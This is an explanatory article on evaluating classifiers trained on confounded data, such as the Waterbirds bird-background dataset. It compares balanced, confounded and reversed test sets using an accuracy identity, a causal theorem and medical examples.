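# Balanced test sets for models trained on confounded data

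## What confounded training data does to a test score

A classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as the type of bird in a photograph or the presence of a tumour in a scan. Developers fit the model to a training set, whose labels they know, and then estimate its accuracy on a test set of examples not used in training. They usually create both sets by randomly dividing one collection. If a feature that should not matter matches the label in most of the collection, the model can get most answers right in both sets by using that feature. One remedy is a balanced test set, in which the feature and the label are unrelated, however closely they were related in training. Researchers disagree about when this is the right test to run, and most of their disagreement depends on a simple calculation.

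### One bird task, four groups

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, the example dataset that much of this literature uses. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model must classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses the dataset. It prompts a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, to classify the birds and ignore the background.

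The type of bird is the label, the answer that the model is meant to predict. The background is the confounder, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but that the model is not meant to use. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, each holding all the examples that share one label and one background. *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Group | Kind | Training set | Test set |
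|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | aligned | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | aligned | 1,057 | 642 |

The terms in the second column come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a prediction rule that relies on the confounder, here "water means waterbird". An example is aligned if the shortcut classifies it correctly and conflicting if it doesn't. The aligned share, p, is the fraction of a dataset's examples that are aligned. For the Waterbirds training set, it is 4,555 out of 4,795, or 0.95.

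In causal inference, a "confounder" is a common cause of two things, so the background does not qualify. In the bird example, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) identifies the bird's own characteristics as the confounder in this sense, because its build and abilities cause both where it lives and what people classify it as. Many machine-learning papers use the word more loosely for the misleading feature itself, which the survey discourages.

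The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, so a model may well encounter that correlation again after release. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the data were collected, and there is little reason to expect it elsewhere. The problem also occurs in text. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) sets it up with short biographies, where the label is occupation and the confounder is gender, which names and pronouns reveal.

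### Why a random split does not help

A random split assigns each example to the training or the test set without regard to its group, so both sets end up with about the same four proportions and about the same aligned share. Held-out data with the same aligned share as the training data is called a confounded test set. Statisticians value this match because it makes the test score an unbiased estimate of accuracy on more data of the same kind. But it also means that a developer can't tell from the score which rule the model has learned.

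Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape. They point out that at least three rules solve the original task (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and that no amount of test data from the same distribution can distinguish them. By definition, the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer on aligned examples, so only conflicting examples can show which one the network uses.

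Standard training does little to favour the intended rule, because it minimises the average loss over the training examples, and in Waterbirds 95% of those are aligned. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add the most important condition, that the confounder must be relatively easy to learn. Nam and colleagues had tested something similar by swapping the roles of digit and colour in a set of coloured digits, where the two were matched in 99% of the training images. A model trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test data without the correlation, against 96.4% for a model trained on uncorrelated data. A model trained to name the colour, with the digit as confounder, scored 99.97%. So a model trained on confounded data may or may not learn the shortcut, and a developer with only a confounded test set will see a high score either way.

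The same thing happens with real scans. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) arranged breast MRI data so that every training image with a tumour came from a scanner of one magnetic field strength and every image without a tumour came from a scanner of the other. Two standard networks scored 99% on validation patients with the same arrangement, but 52% and 55% on test patients without it. Networks trained on randomly chosen patients scored about 80% on the test patients, so the images contained usable medical information. This case is more extreme than Waterbirds because the training data contained no conflicting examples.

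### The accuracy identity

Let A be a model's accuracy on aligned examples and C its accuracy on conflicting ones. A test set of N examples with aligned share p contains pN aligned examples, of which the model gets ApN right, and (1−p)N conflicting examples, of which it gets C(1−p)N right. Add the two and divide by N:

accuracy = pA + (1−p)C

On a confounded test set with p = 0.95 this is 0.95A + 0.05C. On a test set with p = 0.5 it is (A + C)/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives the drop that a developer sees on moving from the 95:5 test to the 50:50 test:

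drop = (0.95 − 0.5)A − (0.5 − 0.05)C = 0.45(A − C)

The drop depends only on the gap between the two accuracies. It is zero when the accuracies are equal, even if both are low, and it can't exceed 45 points.

One imaginary model uses only the background, so it gets every aligned example right and every conflicting example wrong. Another uses only the bird, which is hard to recognize, so it is right 85% of the time whatever the background. The last column is for a reversed test set, in which the training correlation is reversed and most examples are conflicting.

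| Model | A | C | 95:5 test | 50:50 test | 5:95 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Bird only | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The background model scores ten points higher than the other model on the confounded test but 35 points lower on the 50:50 test. Both results are correct; they differ because the tests mix the same two accuracies in different proportions. The background model's score always equals p, the aligned share, so the two models tie when p is 0.85. Above that level, a developer who chooses by test accuracy will pick the model that ignores the bird.

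The weights also determine how a confounded test affects the choice between less extreme models. One extra point of A adds 0.95 of a point to the 95:5 test score, and one extra point of C adds 0.05. A change that gains one point on aligned examples and loses nineteen on conflicting ones therefore leaves the score unchanged. Developers wouldn't make that trade knowingly, but they can make it by accident if they see only the 95:5 score.

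Sagawa and colleagues applied the identity to all four groups. Their test set is not confounded, so to get an average comparable with the training distribution, they multiplied the accuracy on each group by that group's share of the training set and added up the results. With standard training, the weighted average was 97.3%, while accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. The worst group was probably the waterbirds on land, whose 56 pictures make up 1.2% of the training data. If so, its 40% error rate would have lowered the average by less than half a point.

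The coloured digits of Nam and colleagues give a stronger example. They report accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of every digit-colour pair, and separately on its conflicting part. With ten digits and ten colours, only a tenth of the test set is aligned, so the first score equals 0.1A + 0.9C, where A is accuracy on the aligned images and C is accuracy on the conflicting ones. A can therefore be calculated from the two published scores. When 95% of the training images were aligned, the scores were 77.6% and 75.2%, so A was 99.8%. When 99.5% were aligned, the scores were 35.3% and 28.2%, so A was about 100%. Weighting A and C by their shares of each training set gives confounded test scores of about 98.5% and 99.6%. The score on uncorrelated data fell by 42 points while the confounded score rose by one, so a developer who looked only at the confounded score would have taken the worse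 model for the better one.

This assumes that A and C stay the same when the test set changes. The model's accuracy on each group stays the same if the new set has the same kinds of pictures within each group and differs only in how many it takes from each. But A is an average over two groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so a change in the mix of birds can still shift it. The four-group version of the identity avoids this problem and is safer when classes are unequal in size.

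### Two things that people call "balanced"

The word "balanced" causes a good deal of confusion here, because it has an older and more common meaning in machine learning: equal numbers of examples per class. Equal classes do nothing about confounding. *The Waterbirds training set* has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. Suppose a developer evens this out by discarding landbirds at random until 1,113 remain. About 95% of the survivors will still be on land, so the four cells come out roughly like this:

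| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 1,057 | 56 | 1,113 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 1,113 | 1,113 | 2,226 |

The test set has equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, and equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, so it would pass a check of those totals alone. But the bird still matches its background in 95% of images, so a model that uses only the background still scores 95%.

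Making the label and the confounder independent removes the confounding. The share of land backgrounds has to be the same among landbirds as among waterbirds, so that the background doesn't help predict the bird. One way to do this is to cut every group to the size of the smallest, which is 56 pictures in Waterbirds. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes the procedure for training sets and notes that it brings the aligned share to 0.5. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) compares it with cutting classes to equal size, and describes only the cut by group as breaking the link between the misleading feature and the label. Cutting by group leaves only 224 of 4,795 pictures. It also requires somebody to record the background of every picture, whereas class sizes can be counted from the labels, a practical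 difference that *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) stresses. That probably explains why classes are so often balanced instead of groups. *Change is Hard* (2023) lists class imbalance and spurious correlation as different kinds of shift between training and test data.

Label and background can be independent even when the four groups they form differ in size. The Waterbirds test set has 4,510 landbirds and 1,284 waterbirds, but each kind of bird appears on land exactly half the time. Label and background are therefore independent, half the set is aligned, and the background-only model scores 50%. Because the classes are unequal, however, a model that always answers "landbird" scores 78%. Group-averaged accuracy, the unweighted mean of the accuracies on the four groups, corrects for this. That model gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, so it averages 50%.

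People often describe a balanced two-class test, in which label and background are independent, as a 50:50 test, in which half the images are aligned. The two descriptions agree only if either the labels or the backgrounds are evenly split. If 80% of the images show landbirds and, independently, 80% have land backgrounds, the aligned share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The background-only model therefore scores 68%, although the background carries no information about the bird. When the classes are equal in size, half the images are aligned exactly when label and background are independent.

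### Three choices of test data

Once a developer has the accuracy on each group, they can calculate the score on any mixture of the groups by weighting those accuracies. Researchers disagree about which mixture to use. Some favour a balanced one, and *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) gives a causal argument for making the label and the confounder independent. Others would keep the mixture in the training data, because models are often used on similar data. A third group wants a harsher test. Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. The image benchmark Spawrious reverses the correlation. According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, one version pairs each class with two backgrounds in training and swaps the pairings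 in the test set.

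## The case for a balanced test set

People who favour a balanced test want a model that recognises birds, so they think following the background should neither raise nor lower its score. The score then reflects how well the model uses the bird. Following the background raises the score on a 95:5 test, where the background matches the bird in most pictures, and lowers it on a reversed test.

### A test on which the shortcut earns nothing

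Two hypothetical models both recognise the bird in 70% of pictures, whatever the background. In the other 30%, the bird is too small or blurred to identify, so one model guesses at random between the two classes, while the other uses the background.

| When the bird is unclear, the model | 95:5 test | 50:50 test | 5:95 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| guesses at random | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| follows the background | 98.5% | 85% | 71.5% |

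The two models are equally good at recognising birds. Following the background raises the score by 13.5 points on the 95:5 test and lowers it by 13.5 points on the 5:95 test. It makes no difference on the 50:50 test, because guessing an unclear bird from its background is right half the time, the same as guessing at random.

"No penalty" has a narrow meaning here, though. A model that relies on the background even when the bird is in plain view scores 50% on the balanced test, the same as random guessing and 35 points below both models in the table. It loses those points because it doesn't use the bird, which is a reliable clue.

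A balanced test set also lets developers keep all their training data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) computes its measures of shortcut use on a balanced test set to find out whether an image model relies on cues to a sensitive attribute. According to the paper, balancing the training data often shrinks it and lowers performance. A developer can instead train on all the data, run the measures on a balanced test set, and discard training examples only if the imbalance proves harmful.

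### The causal argument

Makar and colleagues turn this position into a theorem. They use Y for the label (the kind of bird), V for the confounder (the background) and X for the input (the picture). A fourth variable, X*, stands for everything in the picture that depends on the label, such as the bird's beak, build and plumage. A causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, connects the four:

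Y → X* → X ← V

The kind of bird affects its appearance, and the picture shows the bird against a background. A dashed line with two arrowheads also joins Y and V, which means that they are correlated although neither causes the other. For example, moving a duck to a forest does not make it a landbird. An unrecorded third factor, such as where the photographers worked, produces the correlation.

Given this graph, the probability of any combination of label, background and picture is a product of four factors:

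P(Y) × P(V | Y) × P(X* | Y) × P(X | X*, V)

The four factors are how common each kind of bird is, how often that kind appears on each background, what birds of that kind look like, and how a given bird and background combine into a picture. Makar and colleagues hold three of the factors fixed and let P(V | Y) vary freely. This gives a family of distributions that includes a 95:5 dataset and the 50:50 and 5:95 versions with the same mix of birds. They call a predictor risk-invariant if its expected loss, or risk, is the same on every distribution in the family.

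One member of the family is the unconfounded distribution P°. In P°, each kind of bird appears on land and on water in the same proportions as in the training data as a whole, so P°(V | Y) = P(V). Y and V are then independent, and the dashed line disappears from the graph. By Proposition 1, the best possible predictor under P° uses only X*, and it is also the best risk-invariant predictor on every member of the family.

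Under P°, the only path from the label to the picture runs through X*. Given what the bird looks like, the rest of the picture adds no information about the label, so the best prediction from X is the same as the best prediction from X*. A model given only the picture can make this prediction, because X* can be computed from X. Its risk depends on how common each kind of bird is and on what the birds look like. Both are the same throughout the family, so the risk is too. No other risk-invariant predictor can have a lower risk, because it would also have that lower risk under P°, where the first predictor is already the best possible.

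The first step requires independence, as a small calculation shows. Suppose landbirds and waterbirds are equally common, and a picture shows a bird standing on land, with visible features that are four times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds.

- In a 95:5 distribution, a land background is 19 times as common with landbirds as with waterbirds. The odds that this is a waterbird are 4 to 19, or about 17%, so the best predictor answers "landbird".
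- In P°, the background leaves the odds alone. They stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, and the best predictor answers "waterbird".

Each answer is right for its own distribution. A developer who selects models by their 95:5 score is selecting for models that follow the background when it conflicts with the bird's appearance, and more data of the same kind won't change that. The conflict disappears only if the bird's appearance is always enough to classify it, because a perfect bird recogniser is then the best predictor on both distributions. Makar and colleagues concentrate on this kind of task, where a robust predictor could in principle do as well as any other on the training distribution, but models learn the shortcut anyway.

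P° is not always a 50:50 distribution. In the Waterbirds training set, 77% of the pictures show landbirds and 74% have land backgrounds, so under P° the background matches the bird about 63% of the time. The proof requires only that class and background be independent, so it also holds if half of each class appears on each background. The choice between these two distributions changes the scores of models that use the background, but it doesn't change which predictor is best.

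Makar and colleagues also ran a version of the bird task with gulls and warblers. They trained networks on data from P° and tested them on sets in which the link between bird and background varied widely. Every method performed well across these sets, including a standard network without protection against shortcuts. When they trained on data in which the background matched the bird 90% of the time, the methods differed in performance, most of all on test sets far from the training distribution.

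### What the theorem assumes

The proof holds only if X* can be recovered from the picture. Pasted birds probably come close to meeting this condition, since the whole bird stays visible on any background, but real photographs often don't. If a duck's webbed feet are under water, for example, the background hides some of the information used for prediction, so even a model that uses only the bird will do worse on some backgrounds than on others.

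Makar and colleagues also assume overlap, meaning that every combination of label and confounder that would occur under independence also occurs in the source data. Waterbirds barely satisfies this, with 56 waterbirds on land. The breast scans of Won and colleagues do not, because every tumour image came from one type of scanner. Makar and colleagues need the assumption because they estimate risk under P° by giving rare combinations more weight, which is impossible when a combination has no images.

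Two further limits follow from how they define the family. P(Y) is the same for every member, so the theorem does not cover a region where waterbirds are more common. V must also be a feature that someone has already identified. Makar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that deciding which features a predictor should not use takes judgement about the particular problem. The proof assumes that someone has already decided the background is irrelevant. A person who thinks a model should use the background, because ducks do live near water, can accept the proof and still not want a balanced test.

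### From the best predictor to an actual model

Proposition 1 is about the best possible predictor under P°, so a developer can't conclude from it that a particular model has invariant risk just because the model does well on balanced data. The two imaginary models in the table above both score 85% on the balanced test, but one has constant risk across the family, while the other's accuracy differs by 27 points between the 95:5 and 5:95 tests.

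The accuracy identity explains why. Take a two-class test set in which each class has the same aligned share q, and keep the mix of birds fixed. As before, A is accuracy on aligned examples and C is accuracy on conflicting ones:

accuracy = qA + (1 − q)C

As q rises from 0 to 1, accuracy moves along a straight line from C, the score on a fully reversed test, to A, the score on a fully aligned one. At q = 0.5 it is (A + C)/2. The same holds for risk, which Makar and colleagues write in one of their proofs as a weighted sum of the risks on the four groups. The balanced score therefore gives the height of the line at its midpoint but does not measure its slope. The model that guesses has A = C = 85%, and the model that falls back on the background has A = 100% and C = 70%, so both score 85% on the balanced test.

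*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a standard network's accuracy on each of the four groups in the Waterbirds test set, from a single training run. Pooling the groups gives 98.3% on aligned pictures and 73.3% on conflicting ones. The midpoint, 85.8%, matches the overall accuracy reported in the paper.

A partial fix is to report the gap between A and C next to the balanced score. If both classes have the same aligned share, accuracy differs from the balanced score by at most half the gap, which is 12.5 points for Kumar's network. However, a zero gap doesn't establish invariance. Suppose a model identifies 95% of birds on land and 75% of birds on water, regardless of kind, because water makes birds harder to see. With equal classes, A and C are both 85%, so the gap is zero. But the model scores 75% on a dataset where every bird is on water, which belongs to the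 family because P(V | Y) can take any value. To rule out this case, a developer needs the accuracy on all four groups.

The chest X-ray experiment by Makar and colleagues gives a real example of models that a balanced score fails to distinguish. The models had to tell scans showing pneumonia from clear ones, and the confounder was the patient's sex. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. They tested each model on data with the training association and on data without it, and averaged the results over five simulations.

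| Training method | Confounded test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Rare combinations weighted up | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty for encoding sex, no weighting | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty for encoding sex within each class | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The three methods score within 0.02 of each other on the balanced test, about the size of the standard errors, but differ by up to 0.13 on the confounded test. The weighted network evidently still gets a good deal of its confounded score from the patient's sex. The other two depend on sex much less. This difference is not visible in the balanced column alone.

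Makar and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, a low balanced risk implies low risk across the whole family if a second measurement is also small. This measurement is the maximum mean discrepancy between the network's internal representations of images with one confounder value and its representations of images with the other. It is the largest difference in a function's average value between the two sets, over all functions in a chosen class. If this discrepancy is at most τ under P°, the model's risk on any member of the family is less than its balanced risk plus 2τ. The proof assumes that the label can be computed from the representation and that the loss meets a technical condition.

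### Equal counts for every pair

In 2020, Nam and colleagues explicitly defined a balanced test set, which they called the "unbiased evaluation set". It contains the same number of examples for every pair of label and confounder values. They made a second, "bias-conflicting" set by removing the aligned examples from the first.

Their best-known use of it is with coloured digits. They drew ten colours at random and paired each handwritten digit with one of them. An aligned training image shows a digit in its paired colour, with some random variation, and a conflicting image shows it in one of the other nine. They kept the training set at 60,000 images and changed only the aligned share. They did the same with photographs of ten kinds of object, where the confounder was a type of image corruption such as snow, fog or pixelation. The scores below are for models with standard training, measured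 on the balanced test set and averaged over three runs.

| Aligned share in training | Conflicting digit images in training | Coloured digits | Corrupted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,000 | 77.63% | 45.24% |
| 98% | 1,200 | 62.29% | 30.21% |
| 99% | 600 | 50.34% | 22.72% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 35.34% | 17.93% |

The 50.34% in the third row is five times the score of a model that uses only colour. Such a model scores 10% because only a tenth of these test images are aligned. With k classes and k matching confounder values, the aligned share of such a test set is 1/k, and so is the score of the shortcut, which is therefore 50% only when there are two classes. The network in the third row must have learned a fair amount about the shapes of digits from its 600 conflicting images, and possibly from the aligned ones.

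The midpoint rule also applies only to two classes. With ten, the balanced score lies close to C, the score on conflicting images. The principle behind the test still holds, because a model that follows the colour scores exactly the same as random guessing. But partial reliance on the shortcut lowers the balanced score much more with ten classes than with two, so the two scores should not be compared directly.

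A network can score badly on a balanced test, as in the last column, because it relies on the confounder or because the task is hard. In a further experiment, Nam and colleagues kept the aligned share at 99% and made the corruption more severe. The balanced score on the first set of corruptions fell from 35.37% at the mildest level to 22.72% at the strongest. Severe corruption is an easier shortcut to learn, but, as they note, it also makes the objects harder to recognise. To separate the two explanations, they trained the same network on uncorrelated data with the strongest corruption, and it scored 80.00%. The objects were still recognisable, so most of the shortfall comes from the correlation.

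Nam and colleagues could include equal numbers of images for every pair of label and confounder because they coloured and corrupted the images themselves. They could not do this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the label was hair colour or heavy make-up and the confounder was gender. They used group-averaged accuracy instead. With hair colour as the label, a model trained in the standard way scored 70.25% on this measure and 52.52% on the conflicting pairs.

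### Why Waterbirds has a balanced test set

Waterbirds, the most widely used balanced test set in this literature, has a different origin. Sagawa and colleagues started from a bird-photograph collection's official division into training and test pictures. They set aside a random fifth of the training pictures for validation, which means choosing settings such as the learning rate before the final test. The remaining training pictures got the 95:5 backgrounds, while the validation and test sets have each kind of bird split evenly between land and water. The two classes stay unequal in size, so Waterbirds would not qualify as balanced by Nam and colleagues' definition.

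Sagawa and colleagues say they chose this design to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. The test set has 1,284 waterbirds. If they had followed the training proportions, only about 64 of them would have been on land, and a single mistake would have moved that group's accuracy by 1.6 points. With the 642 they used, a mistake moves it by less than 0.2 points. They add that they could do this only because they made the pictures themselves. For CelebA and their dataset of sentence pairs, they could not produce more examples of the rare groups.

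*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a version of Waterbirds whose validation set is skewed like the training set. Of the 1,199 validation pictures, 13 show a waterbird on land. Each one accounts for almost eight percentage points of accuracy on that group, so a developer who compares two settings by their worst-group accuracy may be choosing between them based on one or two pictures.

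Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that developers would not normally have a balanced validation set like theirs. They used it to compare training methods under stable settings, and expected tuning on skewed data to be harder and noisier. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, treat the lack of such a set as the main practical obstacle. Their method groups the training pictures by visual similarity, without using background labels, then uses an image generator to produce extra training pictures and a synthetic validation set with equal numbers from each group. They then retrain the classifier's last layer on that validation set. On Waterbirds, they report a worst-group accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 73.2% for standard training.

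Their comparison table also suggests that the choice of validation data matters a lot. On CelebA, Nam and colleagues' method reaches a worst-group accuracy of 77.2% when group labels are available for validation and 24.4% when they are not. If developers choose settings by a score that rewards the shortcut, a balanced test at the end will reveal the problem too late to prevent it. The argument for balance therefore applies to validation data at least as strongly as to test data.

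Other recent work also uses skewed training data and balanced test data for images other than bird pictures. *SpurCon* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, begins with generated images of shapes with one or two holes on striped or dotted backgrounds. The training set is split 95:5, the validation set has intermediate proportions, and the test set is balanced. The paper then uses a collection of 36,679 X-ray scans, with the training data split about 98:2 within each class and the test data split evenly.

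A paper can use a balanced test set without reporting a balanced score. For standard training on Waterbirds, Kumar reports an average accuracy of 85.8% and Sagawa and colleagues report 97.3%, but most of this gap comes from how the averages are calculated. Kumar's figure is the plain accuracy over the test pictures, while Sagawa's is weighted to the training proportions. Weighting Kumar's four group accuracies in the same way gives 97.0%. Anyone comparing "average accuracy" across Waterbirds papers has to check which average each paper uses.

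## The case for testing on the training distribution

Developers test a model to find out how often it will be right when people use it. Suppose an app will sort pictures from birdwatchers, and 95% of those pictures will show a bird on its usual background, as in the training data. A 95:5 test then estimates the app's accuracy for its users. A 50:50 test estimates its accuracy on a mix of pictures the app won't receive, with half of the birds on an unusual background. The theorem of Makar and colleagues doesn't settle which test to use here, because it identifies the best predictor for data in which bird and background are unrelated, and in the birdwatchers' pictures they are related.

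On this view, the background is evidence about what an image shows, just as a lake helps a person work out what a distant shape on it is. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for catching models that rely on backgrounds, accepts that people use context and that this is not always harmful. It treats a background as harmful when the background alone can trigger a prediction, with no animal of that class in the picture.

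### The break-even point

Suppose that landbirds and waterbirds are equally common, the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures, and the bird's visible features point to the right answer in 85%. Suppose also that the two clues are independent given the label, so a duck in the forest is no harder to recognise than a duck on a lake. Multiplying the probabilities gives four cases:

| | Background right | Background wrong |
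|---|---|---|
| Bird features right | 80.75% | 4.25% |
| Bird features wrong | 14.25% | 0.75% |

The clues disagree in 18.5% of pictures, and the background is right in 77% of those (14.25 of the 18.5 points). The most accurate rule therefore follows the background when the clues disagree. When they agree, it gives the answer they share, so it matches the background in every picture. It is right 95% of the time without using the bird.

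Let q be the share of aligned pictures among those that people send in after release. The background rule's accuracy equals q, while a rule that uses only the bird is right on 85% of pictures whatever q is. The background rule is therefore more accurate in use only if q is above 85%.

The same calculation works for any two models. If the first has accuracy A₁ on aligned pictures and C₁ on conflicting ones, and the second has A₂ and C₂, they tie when

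qA₁ + (1 − q)C₁ = qA₂ + (1 − q)C₂

Solving for q gives the break-even share:

q* = (C₂ − C₁) / [(C₂ − C₁) + (A₁ − A₂)]

Here C₂ − C₁ is how much worse the first model does than the second on conflicting pictures, and A₁ − A₂ is how much better it does on aligned ones. For the two bird rules, q* is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15), or 85%.

To choose between two models, a developer only needs to know whether the share of aligned pictures in use will be above or below q*, which is 85% here. The 95:5 test leads to the right choice for any share above 85%, and the 50:50 test does so for any share below it. If the share falls from 95% to 90% after release, the 95:5 test still leads to the right choice, although it overstates the background rule's accuracy by five points. If the share falls to 80%, the 50:50 test leads to the right choice, even though 80:20 is far from 50:50.

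Developers seldom know q in advance. Accuracy is linear in q, so expected accuracy depends only on the expected value of q. Suppose a developer thinks the correlation will either persist at 95% or vanish, leaving q at 50%. The background rule has the higher expected accuracy only if the chance of persistence is above 78%. If the alternative is a full reversal, with q at 5%, the chance must be above 89%. Both thresholds are high for a gain of ten points, and the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious.

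The 85% figure also depends on every bird being equally hard to recognise. The earlier model that identified the bird in 70% of pictures and used the background for the rest has an accuracy of 0.7 + 0.3q. The model that guessed at random for the rest has an accuracy of 85%, so the model that uses the background is more accurate whenever q is above 50%. The bird alone gives the right answer 85% of the time in both versions of the example, but a model that uses the background only when the bird is unclear needs a much weaker correlation to be more accurate.

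*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports measurements from a real network that come close to this second case. It gives a Waterbirds classifier's accuracy on 1,000 test pictures, first unaltered and then with everything outside the model's own foreground segments painted a uniform colour. The published table numbers the groups from 0 to 3, and the names below are correct if it uses the usual order. The last row is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by group sizes in the Waterbirds training set.

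| | Whole picture | Foreground only |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| Landbird on water | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 77.0% | 84.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 98.2% | 89.3% |
| Average over the test pictures | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Average at training proportions | 96.5% | 88.4% |

Seeing the background raises the network's accuracy by about half a point on the balanced mix and eight points on the training mix. It adds 8.9 points on aligned pictures and subtracts between 7.1 and 7.6 on conflicting ones, so it helps overall when more than about 46% of pictures are aligned. A developer who expected any positive correlation between bird and background in use would keep the background. The gain may be overstated, because nobody retrained the network on masked pictures, and a model trained on birds alone might do better than 88%.

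Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that making a model ignore a misleading feature can lower its accuracy even on balanced data, where every label occurs equally often with every value of that feature. It can also make the model more susceptible to other misleading features. Their proofs cover a simple kind of linear model, but their experiments with online comments and celebrity photographs suggest that the results hold more widely. They also describe a training method that removes the feature without reducing overall accuracy.

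### Common sense as a correlation

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, raise a broader objection from language research. They criticise adding or deleting training examples until simple features no longer predict the label. The strictest version they discuss applies this to every word, so in a set of film reviews, "amazing" would have to appear as often in bad reviews as in good ones.

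Schwartz and Stanovsky's main example is the question "who is the president of the U.S.?" If the surrounding text is about 2019, the answer is Donald Trump, and if it is about the first season of *The West Wing*, the answer is Josiah Bartlet. With no context, the sensible answer when they wrote was Joe Biden. They call this a fallback, and they think the ability to use one is central to understanding language because speakers leave so much unsaid. Common sense also relies on fallbacks. People are usually happy to receive a gift, although some are disappointed. A dataset with equal numbers of happy and disappointed recipients would prevent a model from learning that people are usually happy.

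Critics of balancing also doubt that dataset builders can find the right amount of balance. Suppose a sentiment model is trained on four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word appears equally often in both classes, so the set is balanced by word. But the model can memorise the word pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean giving each phrase both labels, which would leave the model nothing to learn.

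This second argument has little force against a test like Waterbirds, which balances one named feature and leaves the bird as informative about the label as before. The argument about fallbacks is stronger. Schwartz and Stanovsky direct it at training data, and they ask for larger test sets, but part of it also applies to test data. Suppose a test contains stories in which someone receives a gift, with no hint of their reaction. If half of the recipients are happy, a model that has learned that gifts usually please people scores no better than one that guesses. Whether that is a fault in the test depends on whether the developer wanted the model to have this knowledge.

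Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that some correlations do not deserve this protection. In a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, the words "cat" and "sleeping" tend to appear with the label "contradiction" because of how the annotators wrote the sentences. There is no reason to expect this link in other text, so a test with the same link rewards a model for learning the annotators' habits. Fallback answers also go out of date. A model that still names Joe Biden as the U.S. president has been wrong since January 2025, but a test set collected in 2022 would count that answer as correct.

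They make another exception for social stereotypes, such as the link between gender and occupation. A model that sorts biographies by occupation may well be more accurate on real biographies if it uses the pronouns. An employer who screens applicants with the model could still find that use unacceptable, and in some settings it may be illegal. The break-even point is irrelevant in these cases because the developer has ruled out using the pronouns at any value of q.

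For unclear cases, Schwartz and Stanovsky often prefer a model that declines to answer or asks for more information. They gave a sentiment classifier a sentence saying only that, to the writer's "great surprise", a film was different from what the writer had expected. The classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Ordinary accuracy gives no credit for declining to label such a sentence, whether the test set is balanced or confounded.

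### Prevalence and context in medicine

Doctors routinely use information about who their patients are, and prevalence, the share of patients who have a disease, is the simplest example. Suppose a patient's blood counts are four times as common among people with dengue as among people without it. At a clinic where 30% of patients have dengue, this patient has a 63% chance of having it. At a clinic where 5% have it, the chance is 17%. A model calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people would give 80%, which is too high for both clinics.

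*Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, published in 2025, describes this problem in real patients. When the researchers applied a dengue model to other datasets, it still ranked patients fairly well, but its probabilities were consistently too high or too low because prevalence differed. They could often correct the probabilities if they knew the local prevalence, but they failed to estimate it from the new data without diagnoses. Prevalence is legitimate information to use, but it can change with the seasons, so a clinic has to keep collecting it.

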